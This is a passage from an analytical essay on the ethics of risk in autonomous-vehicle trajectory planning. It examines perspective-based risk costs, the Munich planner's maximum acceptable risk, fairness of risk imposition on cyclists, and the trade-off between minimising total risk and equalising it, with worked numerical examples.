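Tolksdorf and colleagues conclude that considering other road users' viewpoints can make the car more efficient, because it can drive assertively when others find it predictable. The merging scenarios support this, since the car travelled 1.7% further with the collective cost at low uncertainty than with the egoistic cost. In the other two groups of scenarios, the car travelled slightly less far with the collective cost at low uncertainty than at high uncertainty. The claim there depends instead on how closely the car kept to its reference path and speed, which did get worse as uncertainty rose. The distances travelled with the collective and egoistic costs always differ by less than 2%, so it is safer to conclude that sharing risk this way barely reduced the distance travelled.

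The altruistic planner was slower at the T-junction with high uncertainty, where it covered 11% less distance than the egoistic planner. Its centre was also closer to that of the nearest vehicle, at 3.6 metres on average compared with 4.1 metres for the egoistic planner. It may have been closer because it waited longer at the junction while others drove past.

None of the other vehicles reacted to the ego vehicle. When it accelerated into the narrow gap, the driver behind could not brake, and nobody could swerve in alarm. This is a serious limitation for assertive driving, because other people's reactions could turn a surprise into a crash.

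### Does the Munich planner ignore asymmetry?

The Munich planner accounts for asymmetry in injury, because the harm formula of Geisslinger and colleagues gives each party its own value. It does not account for asymmetry in uncertainty, because the two parties share one collision probability, which comes only from the ego vehicle's forecasts. Tolksdorf and colleagues say that the planner accounts for neither, which is correct only for uncertainty.

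The planner that Tolksdorf and colleagues tested actually distinguishes less between the two parties' injuries than the Munich planner does. Its severity formula comes from a companion paper by Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*:

s = c · m_ego · m_o / (2(m_ego + m_o)) · V

Here c is a weighting factor for the parts of the two vehicles that collide, and V depends on their speeds and the type of collision. In a head-on collision, for example, V is the sum of the two squared speeds. The mass term stays the same if the two masses are swapped, so it is equal for a 1,500 kg car and the 75 kg pedestrian it hits, although the pedestrian's velocity changes twenty times as much as the car's.

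The weight c could differ between the two parties in a collision, but in the companion paper's worked example, a collision between the front of one car and the side of another has a weight of 20 whichever car is the ego vehicle. The people in a car hit at the driver's door therefore count as no worse off than the people in the car that hits it, although Tolksdorf and colleagues use this same crash to illustrate unequal severity.

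They also had to adjust the formula for the simulations, switching only part of it to the other road user's viewpoint, because severity behaved very differently when they switched the speeds. The differences in their results therefore come mainly from uncertainty about position and direction, and the simulations hardly test their argument about injury. They expect a more suitable severity model to make the risks more asymmetric.

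The simulations also don't compare the new planner with one like the Munich planner. A risk estimate depends on whose injuries it includes and whose information it uses. In the egoistic cost both are the ego vehicle's, and in the altruistic cost both are other people's. The Munich planner includes everyone's injuries but estimates them all from the ego vehicle's information. In Tolksdorf and colleagues' test, a planner of this kind would have driven much like the egoistic one, because their severity formula barely distinguishes between the parties. A fair comparison would need a severity formula that distinguishes between them.

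Such a formula would expose a weakness in the collective cost. The pedestrian in the previous section who was 3 metres from the side of a car's path had a collision probability of about 0.13%, nearly all of it from the chance that she would step towards the car. To calculate the risk from her point of view, however, the planner treats her expected position as certain, on the grounds that people have no uncertainty about their own movements. The only uncertainty left is hers about the car's position. If she can predict that with a standard deviation of half a metre, the probability falls to about one in a billion.

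The pedestrian may well know that she will stay on the kerb, but the planner uses its own best guess in place of her knowledge. The chance that she steps out therefore enters the collective cost only through R(ego←o), as a danger to the car. This would still keep the car away from her in the simulations, because the severity formula assigns about as much harm to the car's side as to hers. A realistic formula would assign the occupants almost no harm from hitting a pedestrian, and most of the penalty for driving close to her would disappear. To avoid this, the planner would have to include its own uncertainty about her in its estimate of her risk, as the Munich planner does.

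### Perceived and actual risk

*Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles* quotes the International Organization for Standardization's definition of risk, which also combines the likelihood and severity of harm. Two people with different information can reasonably assign different probabilities to the same collision. But if the car's software has better information than the driver it is overtaking, it would be odd to protect her by using her less informed estimate, so there would need to be some other reason to take her point of view into account.

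One reason to consider another road user's point of view is that her expectations affect what she does. If she hasn't seen the ego vehicle, she won't make room for it, and if it startles her, she may brake hard or swerve. Both make a collision more likely, so they are part of the actual risk. A planner could include them without a second risk estimate by improving its forecast of her movements, for example by checking whether the ego vehicle has been in her blind spot.

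Fear is also unpleasant even when no collision follows. Tolksdorf and colleagues similarly note that an autonomous vehicle's own passengers may not feel safe on a collision-free trajectory. Planners already penalise jerk and hard acceleration for passengers' comfort, so it would be unfair to ignore the fear of people outside the car. But fright is a much smaller harm than a broken pelvis, and the collective cost averages the two kinds of estimate with equal weights. A 1% risk from the other driver's viewpoint therefore counts as much as a 1% risk to the occupants that the car has calculated from better information.

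People can also misjudge risk badly. A driver looking at his phone perceives no risk, so a planner that literally minimised perceived risk would treat him as the best person to cut in front of. Tolksdorf and colleagues mostly avoid this problem because their planner would represent his inattention as high uncertainty, which usually raises the estimated risk. But the estimate is then closer to what he would calculate if he realised how little he could foresee, and no longer matches the risk he perceives. Someone who is afraid of autonomous cars makes the opposite error and perceives too much risk, and giving him extra room could move the car towards a cyclist who trusts it. It would be hard to justify to the cyclist that she was put in more danger to make him feel more comfortable.

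There is little evidence that people drive with other people's perceptions in mind. Tolksdorf and colleagues say that humans take others' perspectives into account and accept some risk for their benefit, citing *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* for both claims. In that survey, 1,807 people in Germany used a slider to position a picture of an autonomous car between two other road users. Krügel and Uhl told them that a smaller gap made a collision more likely and that any collision would kill everyone involved. On average, participants moved the car closer to the vehicle with fewer people in it, even when they had to imagine sitting in the autonomous car. In a follow-up, 99 of 108 participants correctly identified the middle position as the safest for the autonomous car, so most people probably understood the risk they were accepting. The results support the collective cost over the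 egoistic one, at least as a stated preference. But nobody in the survey drove, and no manoeuvre looked more dangerous to one party than to the other.

Perceived risk therefore deserves some weight, but less than actual risk. A planner could treat it as a comfort cost for people outside the car and use it to choose between trajectories that are about equally safe. In the blind-spot case, the autonomous vehicle would wait to move across until it had driven far enough for the other driver to see it clearly, as long as the delay put nobody else in more danger.

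## Setting a maximum acceptable risk

A car that passes close to a cyclist puts her in danger without asking her. Estimating that danger doesn't settle whether the car may impose it. The Munich planner therefore has a maximum acceptable risk, which a trajectory may exceed only if every available trajectory does. Choosing that limit requires answering the older moral question of when one person may expose another to risk without consent.

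### Risk without consent

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, starts from a right against being put at risk of injury or loss by other people, which other considerations can override. But almost everything people do puts someone at risk. If killing a cyclist would violate her rights, a strict reading also forbids any act that makes her death slightly more likely, so nobody could drive in her town. Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines this as the "Paralysis Problem", because such a right would rule out all ordinary activities.

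One proposed solution to the Paralysis Problem is a threshold below which a risk no longer violates anyone's rights. Hansson, drawing on the philosopher Robert Nozick, objects that stealing a penny violates the owner's rights although the loss is tiny, so a theory of rights has no obvious reason to ignore a tiny probability of death. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* adds that nobody has proposed a credible way to derive the threshold, and that setting one without considering the benefits is implausible. Another solution treats rights as less than absolute and requires compensation for every infringement. Holm finds serious practical problems in both solutions and concludes that the Paralysis Problem seems fatal unless someone gives an adequate account of the threshold. A maximum acceptable risk is such a threshold, so the planner's designers face the same problem.

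Consent doesn't solve the problem either. If driving required everyone's actual consent, any resident could veto anyone else's driving, and Hansson expects this to produce a society of stalemates. Geisslinger rejects advance consent to individual decisions because the planner makes ten of them a second. He thinks people could instead consent to the principles behind the decisions. That is more realistic, but a single objector could still block the principles unless a majority is allowed to overrule her.

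Hansson reaches his answer by correcting a series of simpler rules. The usual method of risk analysis weighs total benefits against total risks, which would let a driver endanger a cyclist whenever he gained more than she lost. Requiring that the cyclist herself gain from each risk is too strict, because she gains nothing from a stranger's trip across town. Hansson next allows people to accept the same risk from one another, as when everyone may drive. He then extends this to different risks, since someone who lives beside one factory may use the products of another. This would still permit a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only marginally better off than it would be outside society. He therefore adds a fairness requirement that a person's exposure must be part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

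If a planner combines risk, travel time and comfort into one score, saving the passengers enough time can outweigh the danger to the cyclist. Hansson rejects this kind of weighing. A maximum acceptable risk limits the trade-off, but whether it satisfies his criterion depends on what the cyclist gains from the system as a whole.

### People who never ride

In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) proposes sorting the people concerned by three roles: those exposed to a risk, those who benefit from it and those who decide about it. One person can have several roles. An autonomous car's passengers are exposed to the risk, but they also benefit from the trip and chose to take it. The manufacturer decides about the risk and benefits from it. A cyclist who never uses an autonomous car is exposed to the risk, has no say in it and gets nothing from this particular trip.

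The argument from reciprocity works fairly well for ordinary driving, where two motorists put each other at similar risk for similar benefits. It is weak here because a cyclist puts the people in a car at almost no risk, and she doesn't make the car trips whose benefits are supposed to make up for the risk she bears.

She might still benefit indirectly. Autonomous vehicles could deliver her groceries and, more importantly, replace human drivers who are more dangerous to her. If they lower her own chance of injury, she benefits from the system even if she never rides in one. A fall in total road deaths would not show that her own risk had fallen. If cheap autonomous travel put many more cars on her route, her risk could rise even though each car was safer than the one it replaced.

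Autonomous vehicles might reduce total deaths and still distribute risk unfairly. The essay *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* imagines that all US cars become autonomous overnight and that deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that all the remaining deaths have one feature in common. That feature could be that every victim is a pedestrian or cyclist. If fewer than 10,000 pedestrians and cyclists died each year before the change, they are worse off and Hansson's criterion is not met. If more than 10,000 did, they are better off, but all the remaining deaths are still theirs, while those who chose the technology travel without any risk of dying. This resembles Hansson's society with the protected class, and he would presumably call it unfair.

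Drivers of conventional cars are in a similar position. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) points out that the way firms program autonomous vehicles can systematically change the kinds and degrees of risk that different groups bear, including people in human-driven cars. The risk is partly reciprocal, since these drivers also endanger the autonomous car.

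Compensation could make the exchange fairer. Endörfer argues that banning highly beneficial activities outright is often indefensible, and that compensating people for the resulting harm is likely to be an important part of any compromise. A trajectory planner can't pay compensation, so institutions would have to. Legal Theory Blog's *Ito on Permitted Risk in the Age of Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a scheme in which public authorities would be liable and manufacturers would contribute to the fund. But compensation after a crash doesn't help people who bear the risk and are never hit, so for them fairness depends on how much risk the cars impose.

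### The limit in the planner

Geisslinger and colleagues make the limit part of a wider validity check. Their Munich planner generates candidate trajectories, estimates their risks and sorts them into four validity levels. Trajectories in the highest level, "valid", are physically possible, lead to no predicted collision and stay within the maximum acceptable risk, R_max. The planner keeps only the trajectories in the highest non-empty level and applies the cost function to them. The car therefore always has a trajectory to follow, even when none is valid.

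If U is the set of all candidates, Geisslinger writes the part of the check that concerns risk as

U_V = {u ∈ U : R(u) ≤ R_max} if at least one u meets the limit, and U_V = U otherwise.

The cost function also changes when no trajectory is valid. The planner drops the terms for mobility and comfort and scores the candidates on J_risk alone until valid trajectories are available again. Geisslinger and colleagues justify this by citing ethics committees' demand that safety come first. J_risk still includes the rules for distributing risk, so the trajectory with the lowest J_risk is not necessarily the one that exceeds the limit by the least. It could put a single person far over the limit.

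The check covers the risks of all detected road users, but the planner combines risks from different collisions only for the ego vehicle. Suppose the limit is 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million) and the ego vehicle has ten neighbours, each of which adds 2 × 10⁻⁸ to its occupants' risk. Their combined risk is about 2 × 10⁻⁷, which exceeds the limit, so the trajectory fails the check. A cyclist surrounded by ten autonomous cars, each of which exposes her to a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸, faces the same combined risk, but all ten cars pass.

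### Overtaking or staying behind

Geisslinger and colleagues illustrate the limit with a car that comes up behind a cyclist. The invented figures below show how the limit works when R_max is 10⁻⁷. The risk cost is the average of the two risks, in units of 10⁻⁷.

| Trajectory | Cyclist's risk | Occupants' risk | Risk cost | Travel time and comfort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake now | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
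| Stay behind | 0.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.3 | 6.0 | 6.3 |

Without a limit, the car overtakes because overtaking has a lower cost (4.0) than staying behind (6.3). With the limit, overtaking is not valid, so the car stays behind.

A designer could get the same result by doubling the weight on risk, which makes the totals 7.0 for overtaking and 6.6 for staying behind. But if the cyclist rides more slowly and the penalty for waiting rises from 6 to 9, the total for staying behind becomes 9.6 and the car overtakes again. A long enough delay can outweigh the risk whatever the weight, but it can't override a limit while a valid alternative exists. Tingvall and Lie describe the same change for roads in general in *The Concept of “Acceptable Risk” Applied to Road Safety Risk Level*: a predefined risk level would make safety a boundary condition of the transport system, where it is now one factor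 in a cost-benefit calculation.

Geisslinger simulated a version of this case with a slow scooter on a rural road and heavy oncoming traffic. Without a limit, the car planned to overtake. The planner accepted more risk as the car's speed fell further below its target, so waiting behind the scooter made it more likely to choose overtaking. With the same cost function and R_max set to 10⁻⁷, the overtaking trajectories became invalid and the car kept its distance, although the software contained no rule about scooters or safe gaps.

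The result depended on how far ahead the planner calculated. Geisslinger used two seconds and warns that with one second the planner can't properly assess the risk of overtaking, so the car may commit to the manoeuvre before the planner has accounted for the danger. Two seconds may also be too short in practice. A car passing a cyclist can spend longer than that in the other lane, so its first trajectory may cover only the beginning of the manoeuvre. If a truck appears once the car is alongside the cyclist, every remaining trajectory may exceed the limit. The car would then brake or accelerate as hard as the risk calculation requires, but the limit would have failed to prevent the situation.

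### What the tests found

Geisslinger, Trauth, Kaljavesi and Lienkamp (2023), in *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning*, evaluated the idea in 2,000 simulated scenarios and concluded that lower limits can reduce the risks in trajectory planning. Geisslinger's dissertation gives detailed results that support this up to a point. He tried four limits, first on a baseline planner whose cost function ignored risk and then on the full Munich planner. In this table, the average risks are in units of 10⁻⁵, and accumulated harm is the total over all scenarios:

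| Limit | Average risk, baseline planner | Average risk, Munich planner | Accumulated harm, Munich planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 | 3.83 | 15.21 |
| 10⁻³ | 8.29 | 3.38 | 14.13 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 7.13 | 2.62 | 13.32 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 7.25 | 2.46 | 12.00 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 8.63 | 2.48 | 12.73 |

The best limit cut accumulated harm by 21%, but it did not make the distribution noticeably fairer, because the shares borne by the car's occupants, other vehicles and vulnerable road users stayed largely the same. Putting risk into the cost function reduced average risk by about 65%, compared with 34% for the best limit on its own.

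The stricter limits did not always help. With the baseline planner, risks above 10⁻⁵ occurred in about 3% of time steps when the limit was 10⁻⁵, compared with 4% when it was 10⁻⁴, but the average risk was slightly higher with the stricter limit because very high risks were more common. One likely reason is that a lower limit more often leaves no trajectory that meets it, and the baseline planner then falls back on a cost function that ignores risk. The Munich planner falls back on a cost function that considers only risk, which would explain why its results barely change between limits of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶.

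The fallback also explains how the average risk can exceed the limit. With the baseline planner and a limit of 10⁻⁵, the average risk was 7.25 × 10⁻⁵, even though 97% of time steps were within the limit. Those steps contributed less than 10⁻⁵ to the average. Most of the risk therefore came from the other 3%, when the limit did not restrict the planner's choice. The average risk in those steps must have been about 2 × 10⁻³, roughly 200 times the limit.

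Lowering the limit from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ did not slow the simulated cars. With the Munich planner, their average speed was 8.68 m/s at the higher limit and 8.75 m/s at the lower one. Geisslinger had expected a car with a very low limit to creep or stop. He attributes the result to the simulation, in which other road users follow fixed paths whatever the car does. They hit a car that stops in front of them, so slow driving is not safe there. For the same reason, we can't use the tests to estimate how much travel time a strict limit would add on a real road. Average speed also doesn't reliably indicate whether the cars completed their journeys. We can't infer the number of collisions from accumulated harm, because a total of 15.21 could come from 16 crashes that were almost certain to injure someone seriously or from 300 minor ones.

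### Choosing the number

No test of this kind can set R_max, because people may have no reason to accept the limit that minimises harm in a simulation. Geisslinger and colleagues ask how much risk society as a whole will accept in exchange for mobility. Society already accepts some risk implicitly through its speed limits and rules on following distance, since lower speeds and longer gaps would save more lives. In their 2023 study of the limit, Geisslinger, Trauth and their co-authors adapt the risk-benefit analysis used to approve medicines, and make a first estimate of the limit by comparing autonomous vehicles with other means of transport.

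Human driving is the most natural baseline, but Geisslinger and colleagues treat it only as a first indication because they expect people to demand much greater safety from a machine. Units are also a problem. *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that criteria for acceptable risk take many forms, such as deaths per year, severe accidents per year or an overall improvement in safety, and that comparing them with the risk of a particular system is not straightforward. R_max is harder than most limits to compare with such criteria, because it applies to the product of collision probability and harm over the next few seconds.

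Engineers could avoid the conversion by running the planner's risk model on recordings of human drivers to see what risks they take when they overtake or wait. This might produce sensible driving. Tolksdorf and colleagues cite earlier work in which a limit on risk made a vehicle behave much like a human driver, though only in surroundings where nothing else moved. The method would also copy human habits, including any tendency to pass cyclists too closely.

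Surveys measure what people would tolerate. CleanTechnica's *Autonomous Cars* (2018) reports one by Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu, who presented 499 people in Tianjin, China, with levels of traffic risk, expressed as deaths per kilometre or per head of population. For each level, respondents chose between "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" and "fully accept". They wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. This gives designers a target of about a fifth to a quarter of the risk from human driving, at least for one city in 2018. But according to CleanTechnica, the questions were about riding in the car. People who will share the road with the car but not ride in it have a stronger claim to be asked, and they might answer differently.

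Regulators have so far mostly described acceptable risk in words rather than numbers. Geisslinger and colleagues quote the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which says that an autonomous vehicle "shall not cause any non-tolerable risk". An engineer can't program that rule without first deciding what risk is tolerable. A later section covers what such legal standards require.

Even if people agreed on a number, its effect would depend on how risk is measured. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) ranks the same trajectories under several measures of risk and concludes that none is best under all of them. One combination of measure and threshold amounts to allowing any collision probability up to 0.001. A measure that considers only the worst case can reverse the choice of trajectory. The Munich limit can allow a severe collision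 if it is unlikely enough, so a community especially concerned about deaths might want a separate limit on them.

A single fixed number is also open to the objection in *Risk Ethics* that it ignores benefits. The same R_max would apply to a car taking someone to hospital and to one fetching a takeaway. This is partly a strength, since a cyclist is in equal danger from both and nobody has to judge how important a trip is. If a community wanted exceptions, it could define them openly, as it does for ambulances, rather than let passengers set their own.

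### From one trajectory to a lifetime

A limit of 10⁻⁷ sounds extremely strict, but it applies to one trajectory. If each trajectory covers two seconds, an hour of driving contains 1,800 of them end to end. For a car that always drove exactly at the limit, and assuming independent risks, the total after n trajectories would be

R_total = 1 − (1 − R_max)ⁿ

That gives about 0.018% for one hour, 5.3% for a year of 300 hours and 93% for 50 years at that rate. At a limit of 10⁻⁵, which produced the least harm in the simulations, the total would pass 99% within the first year.

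These figures are far too pessimistic as forecasts. A car spends most of its time well below the limit, and it drives only a fraction of each trajectory before replanning, so it can still avoid much of the predicted danger. But the check doesn't limit the total risk, because it takes no account of earlier trajectories. A car may approach the limit a thousand times in a day. The check doesn't strictly limit the risk of even a single manoeuvre, since a six-second overtaking manoeuvre could come close to the limit in three successive stretches.

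For the cyclist, the risk accumulates across different cars. Suppose 100 autonomous cars overtake her on each of 220 working days a year, and each exposes her to a risk of exactly 10⁻⁷. Her risk is then about 0.22% a year and 8.4% over forty years, although no car has exceeded the limit. A regular passenger's risk builds up largely in one vehicle, so its manufacturer could add it up, but no manufacturer sees the cyclist's total.

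The same arithmetic applies to whole fleets. Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2025* criticises safety targets such as 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, which seem tiny to one user or non-user but have serious implications across a fleet of more than 100,000 vehicles. At that rate, 100,000 vehicles each driven 500 hours a year for 15 years would cause an expected 0.75 deaths.

It would make more sense to keep R_max the same during a trip and derive it from a long-term target than to give each car a risk budget for the trip. A car that had used up most of its budget would treat the last pedestrian it met more cautiously than the first, for no reason that concerned either of them. With a long-term target, manufacturers would record the risk their cars impose on cyclists, pedestrians and other drivers, and lower R_max if any group's yearly total was too high. Hansson's criterion requires such totals anyway, because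 it depends on whether the whole system works to the cyclist's advantage. Cars from many companies overtake the same cyclist, so a public authority would have to collect the figures and add them together.

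## Lowering total risk and equalising risk

A maximum acceptable risk excludes some trajectories, but many usually remain, and they divide risk between the cyclist and the car's occupants in different ways. The Munich planner chooses among them by adding up penalties from several rules. The total-risk rule favours the trajectory with the least risk overall, and the equality rule favours the one on which people's risks differ least.

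### The two formulas

Geisslinger and colleagues call the total-risk rule the Bayes principle. Its cost is the average risk of the road users the car has detected:

J_B(u) = [R₁(u) + R₂(u) + … + Rₙ(u)] / n

Here n is the number of road users, and R₁(u), R₂(u) and so on are their risks on trajectory u.

The argument for this rule is utilitarian. Utilitarianism judges an action by the total good or harm it does and counts everyone equally, so a small increase in one person's risk is acceptable if other people's risks fall by more in total. Since harm in the Munich planner is the probability of a serious injury, the sum of the risks is roughly the expected number of serious injuries from a trajectory. If the estimates are right, a car that keeps this number low should injure fewer people over the years. The average risk is the risk to someone who is equally likely to be any of the n road users.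 A person who didn't know whether she would be the cyclist or the passenger, and who cared only about her own safety, would want this average as low as possible.

The German ethics commission on automated driving gave the rule qualified support. Geisslinger and colleagues reported in 2021 that the commission rejected sacrificing innocent people to save others, but allowed programmers to minimise the number of victims when they work from probabilities and nobody yet knows who the victims will be. That condition is more likely to hold when a vehicle chooses its lane position than in the last second before a crash, when it may be clear who will be hit.

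The equality rule's cost is the average gap between two road users' risks:

J_E(u) = [sum of |Rᵢ(u) − Rⱼ(u)| over all pairs] / [n(n − 1)/2]

The divisor is the number of pairs. Geisslinger and colleagues added this rule because the total-risk rule can put one person at exceptionally high risk to keep the total low. Geisslinger also argues that people widely accept equal division as the default when they have to cooperate, as they do on the road. He expects the rule, together with the harm formula, to reduce the disadvantage that pedestrians and cyclists face.

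The equality rule compares the risks from each possible collision separately. If two other vehicles are nearby, it compares four figures: each vehicle's risk from a collision with the ego vehicle, and the ego vehicle's risk from a collision with each of them. The planner can calculate a combined risk only for the ego vehicle. Using that figure would make the ego vehicle's occupants look worse off relative to others than they are, and the rule would shift risk away from them. But with separate figures, if the ego vehicle has ten neighbours and all twenty figures are 0.001, the risks count as perfectly equal under the rule, although the ego vehicle's occupants face about ten times the risk that it imposes on any one neighbour.

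### One cyclist, one occupant, three trajectories

In the following invented example, a car is again driving between a truck and a cyclist. The risks are far higher than in ordinary traffic so that the differences are easy to see. The cyclist's figures are for being hit by the car, and the occupant's are for the car hitting the truck. The example leaves out the truck driver's risk and the occupant's small risk from hitting the cyclist.

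| Trajectory | Cyclist: probability, harm | Occupant: probability, harm | Cyclist's risk | Occupant's risk | Total risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004, 0.50 | 0.001, 0.20 | 0.0020 | 0.0002 | 0.0022 | 0.0018 |
| 2 | 0.005, 0.50 | 0.0125, 0.20 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.010, 0.30 | 0.001, 0.20 | 0.0030 | 0.0002 | 0.0032 | 0.0028 |

The total-risk rule picks trajectory 1, where the average risk is 0.0011. The equality rule picks trajectory 2, where the gap is zero. (The maximin rule, which the next section covers, picks trajectory 3 because its worst injury is the least severe.)

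Trajectory 2 equalises the two people's risks by raising both. The cyclist's risk is a quarter higher than on trajectory 1, and the occupant's is more than twelve times as high.

### Levelling down

Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection. Temkin, in *Egalitarianism Defended*, traces the name to a 1991 lecture by Derek Parfit, although opponents of egalitarianism had long made the same point. Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, illustrates it with eyesight. If some people see well and others are partly blind, someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must say it would be in one way better if everyone became completely blind.

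Levelling down is a more practical problem for a trajectory planner than for someone dividing up money. Geisslinger points out that most distribution problems involve a fixed total, such as a sum of money or a number of donated organs, whereas total risk varies between trajectories. When a fixed sum is divided more equally, one person gains what another loses, but a car can equalise risk simply by endangering its own occupants more. In 2021, Geisslinger and colleagues gave an extreme case in which the equality rule selects two certain deaths over an option where one person is safe and the other has a 1% chance of a harm of 0.01.

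They answer by treating equality as one consideration among several. Parfit calls people who hold this view Moderate Egalitarians. They would say that trajectory 2 is better than trajectory 1 in one respect but worse overall, because it is worse for some people and better for no one.

Putting both rules into a weighted sum does not guarantee that verdict. Suppose the planner raises the safest person's risk by a small amount d. The average risk rises by d/n, but her risk is now closer to that of the n − 1 others, so the average gap falls by (n − 1)d divided by n(n − 1)/2, which is 2d/n. If the equality rule has more than half the weight of the total-risk rule, the combined cost of the two rules therefore falls when the planner endangers the safest person for nobody's benefit. Below half, raising anyone's risk always increases that cost. With equal weights, which Geisslinger and colleagues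 used in their first simulations, trajectory 2 would still beat trajectory 1. The weights that Geisslinger later took from a survey give the equality rule less than half the weight of the total-risk rule.

Parfit doesn't think the moderate view fully escapes the objection, since a moral theory should also be right about which facts make an outcome better. He finds it hard to believe, but not absurd, that it would be in any way better if everyone suffered misfortunes that left them equally badly off. He concludes that the objection has considerable force but is not decisive. *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* argues instead that egalitarians can resist the objection without seriously revising their view.

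Parfit suggests that people who want resources shared more equally may really want to help those who are worse off. This explanation is convincing in traffic. People who object to trajectory 1 are presumably worried that the cyclist is in ten times as much danger as the occupant. Trajectory 2 increases the cyclist's danger, so it does not address that worry.

Parfit's alternative is the Priority View, on which there is a stronger reason to benefit people the worse off they are in absolute terms. He compares this to climbers on a mountain, who find it harder to breathe the higher they are, whether or not anyone is below them. A planner could apply a similar idea to risk by squaring each person's risk before adding, so that doubling someone's risk quadruples its contribution to the total. In units of 0.0001, trajectory 1 would score 20² + 2² = 404, trajectory 2 1,250 and trajectory 3 904. Raising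 anyone's risk never improves a trajectory's score under this method. The method adapts the Priority View, which concerns how well people's lives go rather than their danger over the next few seconds.

A defender of trajectory 2 might reply that risk is only a forecast, and that an act can be right even if it lowers everyone's prospects. Parfit accepts this in some cases, but his reasoning doesn't support trajectory 2. Suppose that either Tom or Ted is very badly off, at level 10 on a scale of well-being, and the other is at level 80, but we don't know which is which. We can raise the badly off man to 20 or the well-off man to 91. Helping the well-off man gives each of them a slightly better expected level (50.5 against 50), yet Parfit thinks we should help whoever is at 10. Trajectory 2 doesn't help whoever turns out worse off, because the possible injuries are the same as on trajectory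 1 and both are more likely. If the two collisions are independent, it also makes an unequal outcome more likely, since the chance that exactly one of the two people is seriously injured rises from about 0.22% to 0.50%.

Something like levelling down also appears in Geisslinger's simulations. He ran each rule on its own through 2,000 scenarios and added up the harm from the resulting crashes:

| Harm to | Total-risk rule alone | Equality rule alone |
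|---|---|---|
| The ego vehicle's occupants | 9.32 | 14.74 |
| Everyone else | 5.58 | 5.50 |
| Vulnerable road users (included in "everyone else") | 1.58 | 0.89 |
| Total | 14.90 | 20.24 |

The equality rule reduced harm to vulnerable road users by 0.69, which Geisslinger counts in its favour. But it increased harm to people in other vehicles by 0.61 and harm to the ego vehicle's occupants by 5.42. Most of the extra harm to the occupants was therefore not offset by less harm to anyone else. The reduction for vulnerable road users is also smaller than the harm from one very severe crash, so it may depend on a few scenarios.

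A simple safeguard would be to discard, before comparing gaps, any trajectory that is worse for somebody than another candidate and better for nobody. In the example, this would remove trajectory 2 and also trajectory 3, which raises the cyclist's risk and leaves the occupant's unchanged. The equality rule would then choose only between trajectories that trade one person's safety against another's, which is where the question of fairness arises.

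### Many small risks against one large one

The total-risk rule never levels down, but it can leave one person with nearly all the risk. Suppose one trajectory exposes only a cyclist to risk, at 0.010, and another exposes only eleven other people, at 0.001 each. The totals are 0.010 and 0.011, so a planner following the rule chooses the first trajectory, and the cyclist bears ten times the risk that anyone would have borne on the second.

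The general objection is that a sum lets small effects on many people outweigh a very large effect on one. Dougherty, in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, discusses a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in which a rescuer can help one person only by turning off the power, which would make billions of people miss the climax of the World Cup final. On a utilitarian view, small benefits to enough people always outweigh one person's survival. Anyone who thinks the rescuer should turn off the power has to reject that view.

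In 2021, Geisslinger and colleagues adapted the trolley problem to traffic. The car can either kill one person, a harm of 1, or injure five people, each with a harm of 0.2. Both totals are 1, so the options tie under the total-risk rule. With a sixth person in the group, its total would be 1.2, and under that rule the car would kill the one person rather than injure the six. Under both the equality and maximin rules, the better choice is to hit the group of five.

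How serious this is depends on what the harm scale measures. In the 2021 example, 0.2 stands for a lesser injury, and critics of aggregation object to adding up lesser injuries until they outweigh a death. In the later planner, a harm of 0.2 means a 20% chance of a serious or worse injury. Six such chances amount to 1.2 expected injuries of that severity, so the sum compares injuries of a similar kind. J_B includes nothing as trivial as the missed football match in the World Cup case. The terms for travel time and comfort are a closer parallel, because they weigh small conveniences against somebody's safety.

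Refusing to add risks together can also lead to more people being harmed. If a fleet faced the choice between endangering the cyclist and endangering the eleven others a thousand times, it would seriously injure about ten people by always endangering the cyclist and about eleven by always endangering the others. If there were a hundred others, each at a risk of 0.001, always sparing the cyclist would seriously injure about a hundred people instead of ten. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* describes a more extreme case, in which a hazard will either destroy the leg of one known man in Florida or expose each of forty million Californians to a small risk of death. If we compare people one at a time, his certain loss is worse than any Californian's tiny risk. But if that risk is one in ten million, saving his leg would kill about four Californians.

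Contractualism most clearly forbids adding up benefits and harms across people. It permits conduct only under principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and it usually compares people's objections one by one. Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?*, argues that contractualism can't handle everyday risks such as driving, because the Paralysis Problem would return if small benefits to many people could never justify a risk of serious harm to one. She concludes that only principles that take account of the number of people affected can regulate such conduct. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, is more sympathetic. He thinks a version of contractualism that compares people's prospects in advance explains many common intuitions about whether to save the greater number or those most at risk, but he doubts that it can provide a complete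 ethics of risk.

These replies support adding risks together, but they don't show that the lowest sum is always fair. Preventing one injury in a thousand choices is a weak reason to make the same kind of person bear the risk every time. Squaring the risks before adding them would spare the cyclist when there are eleven others but not when there are a hundred or more. The maximum acceptable risk also helps, because it usually limits how much risk one person can be given to lower the total.

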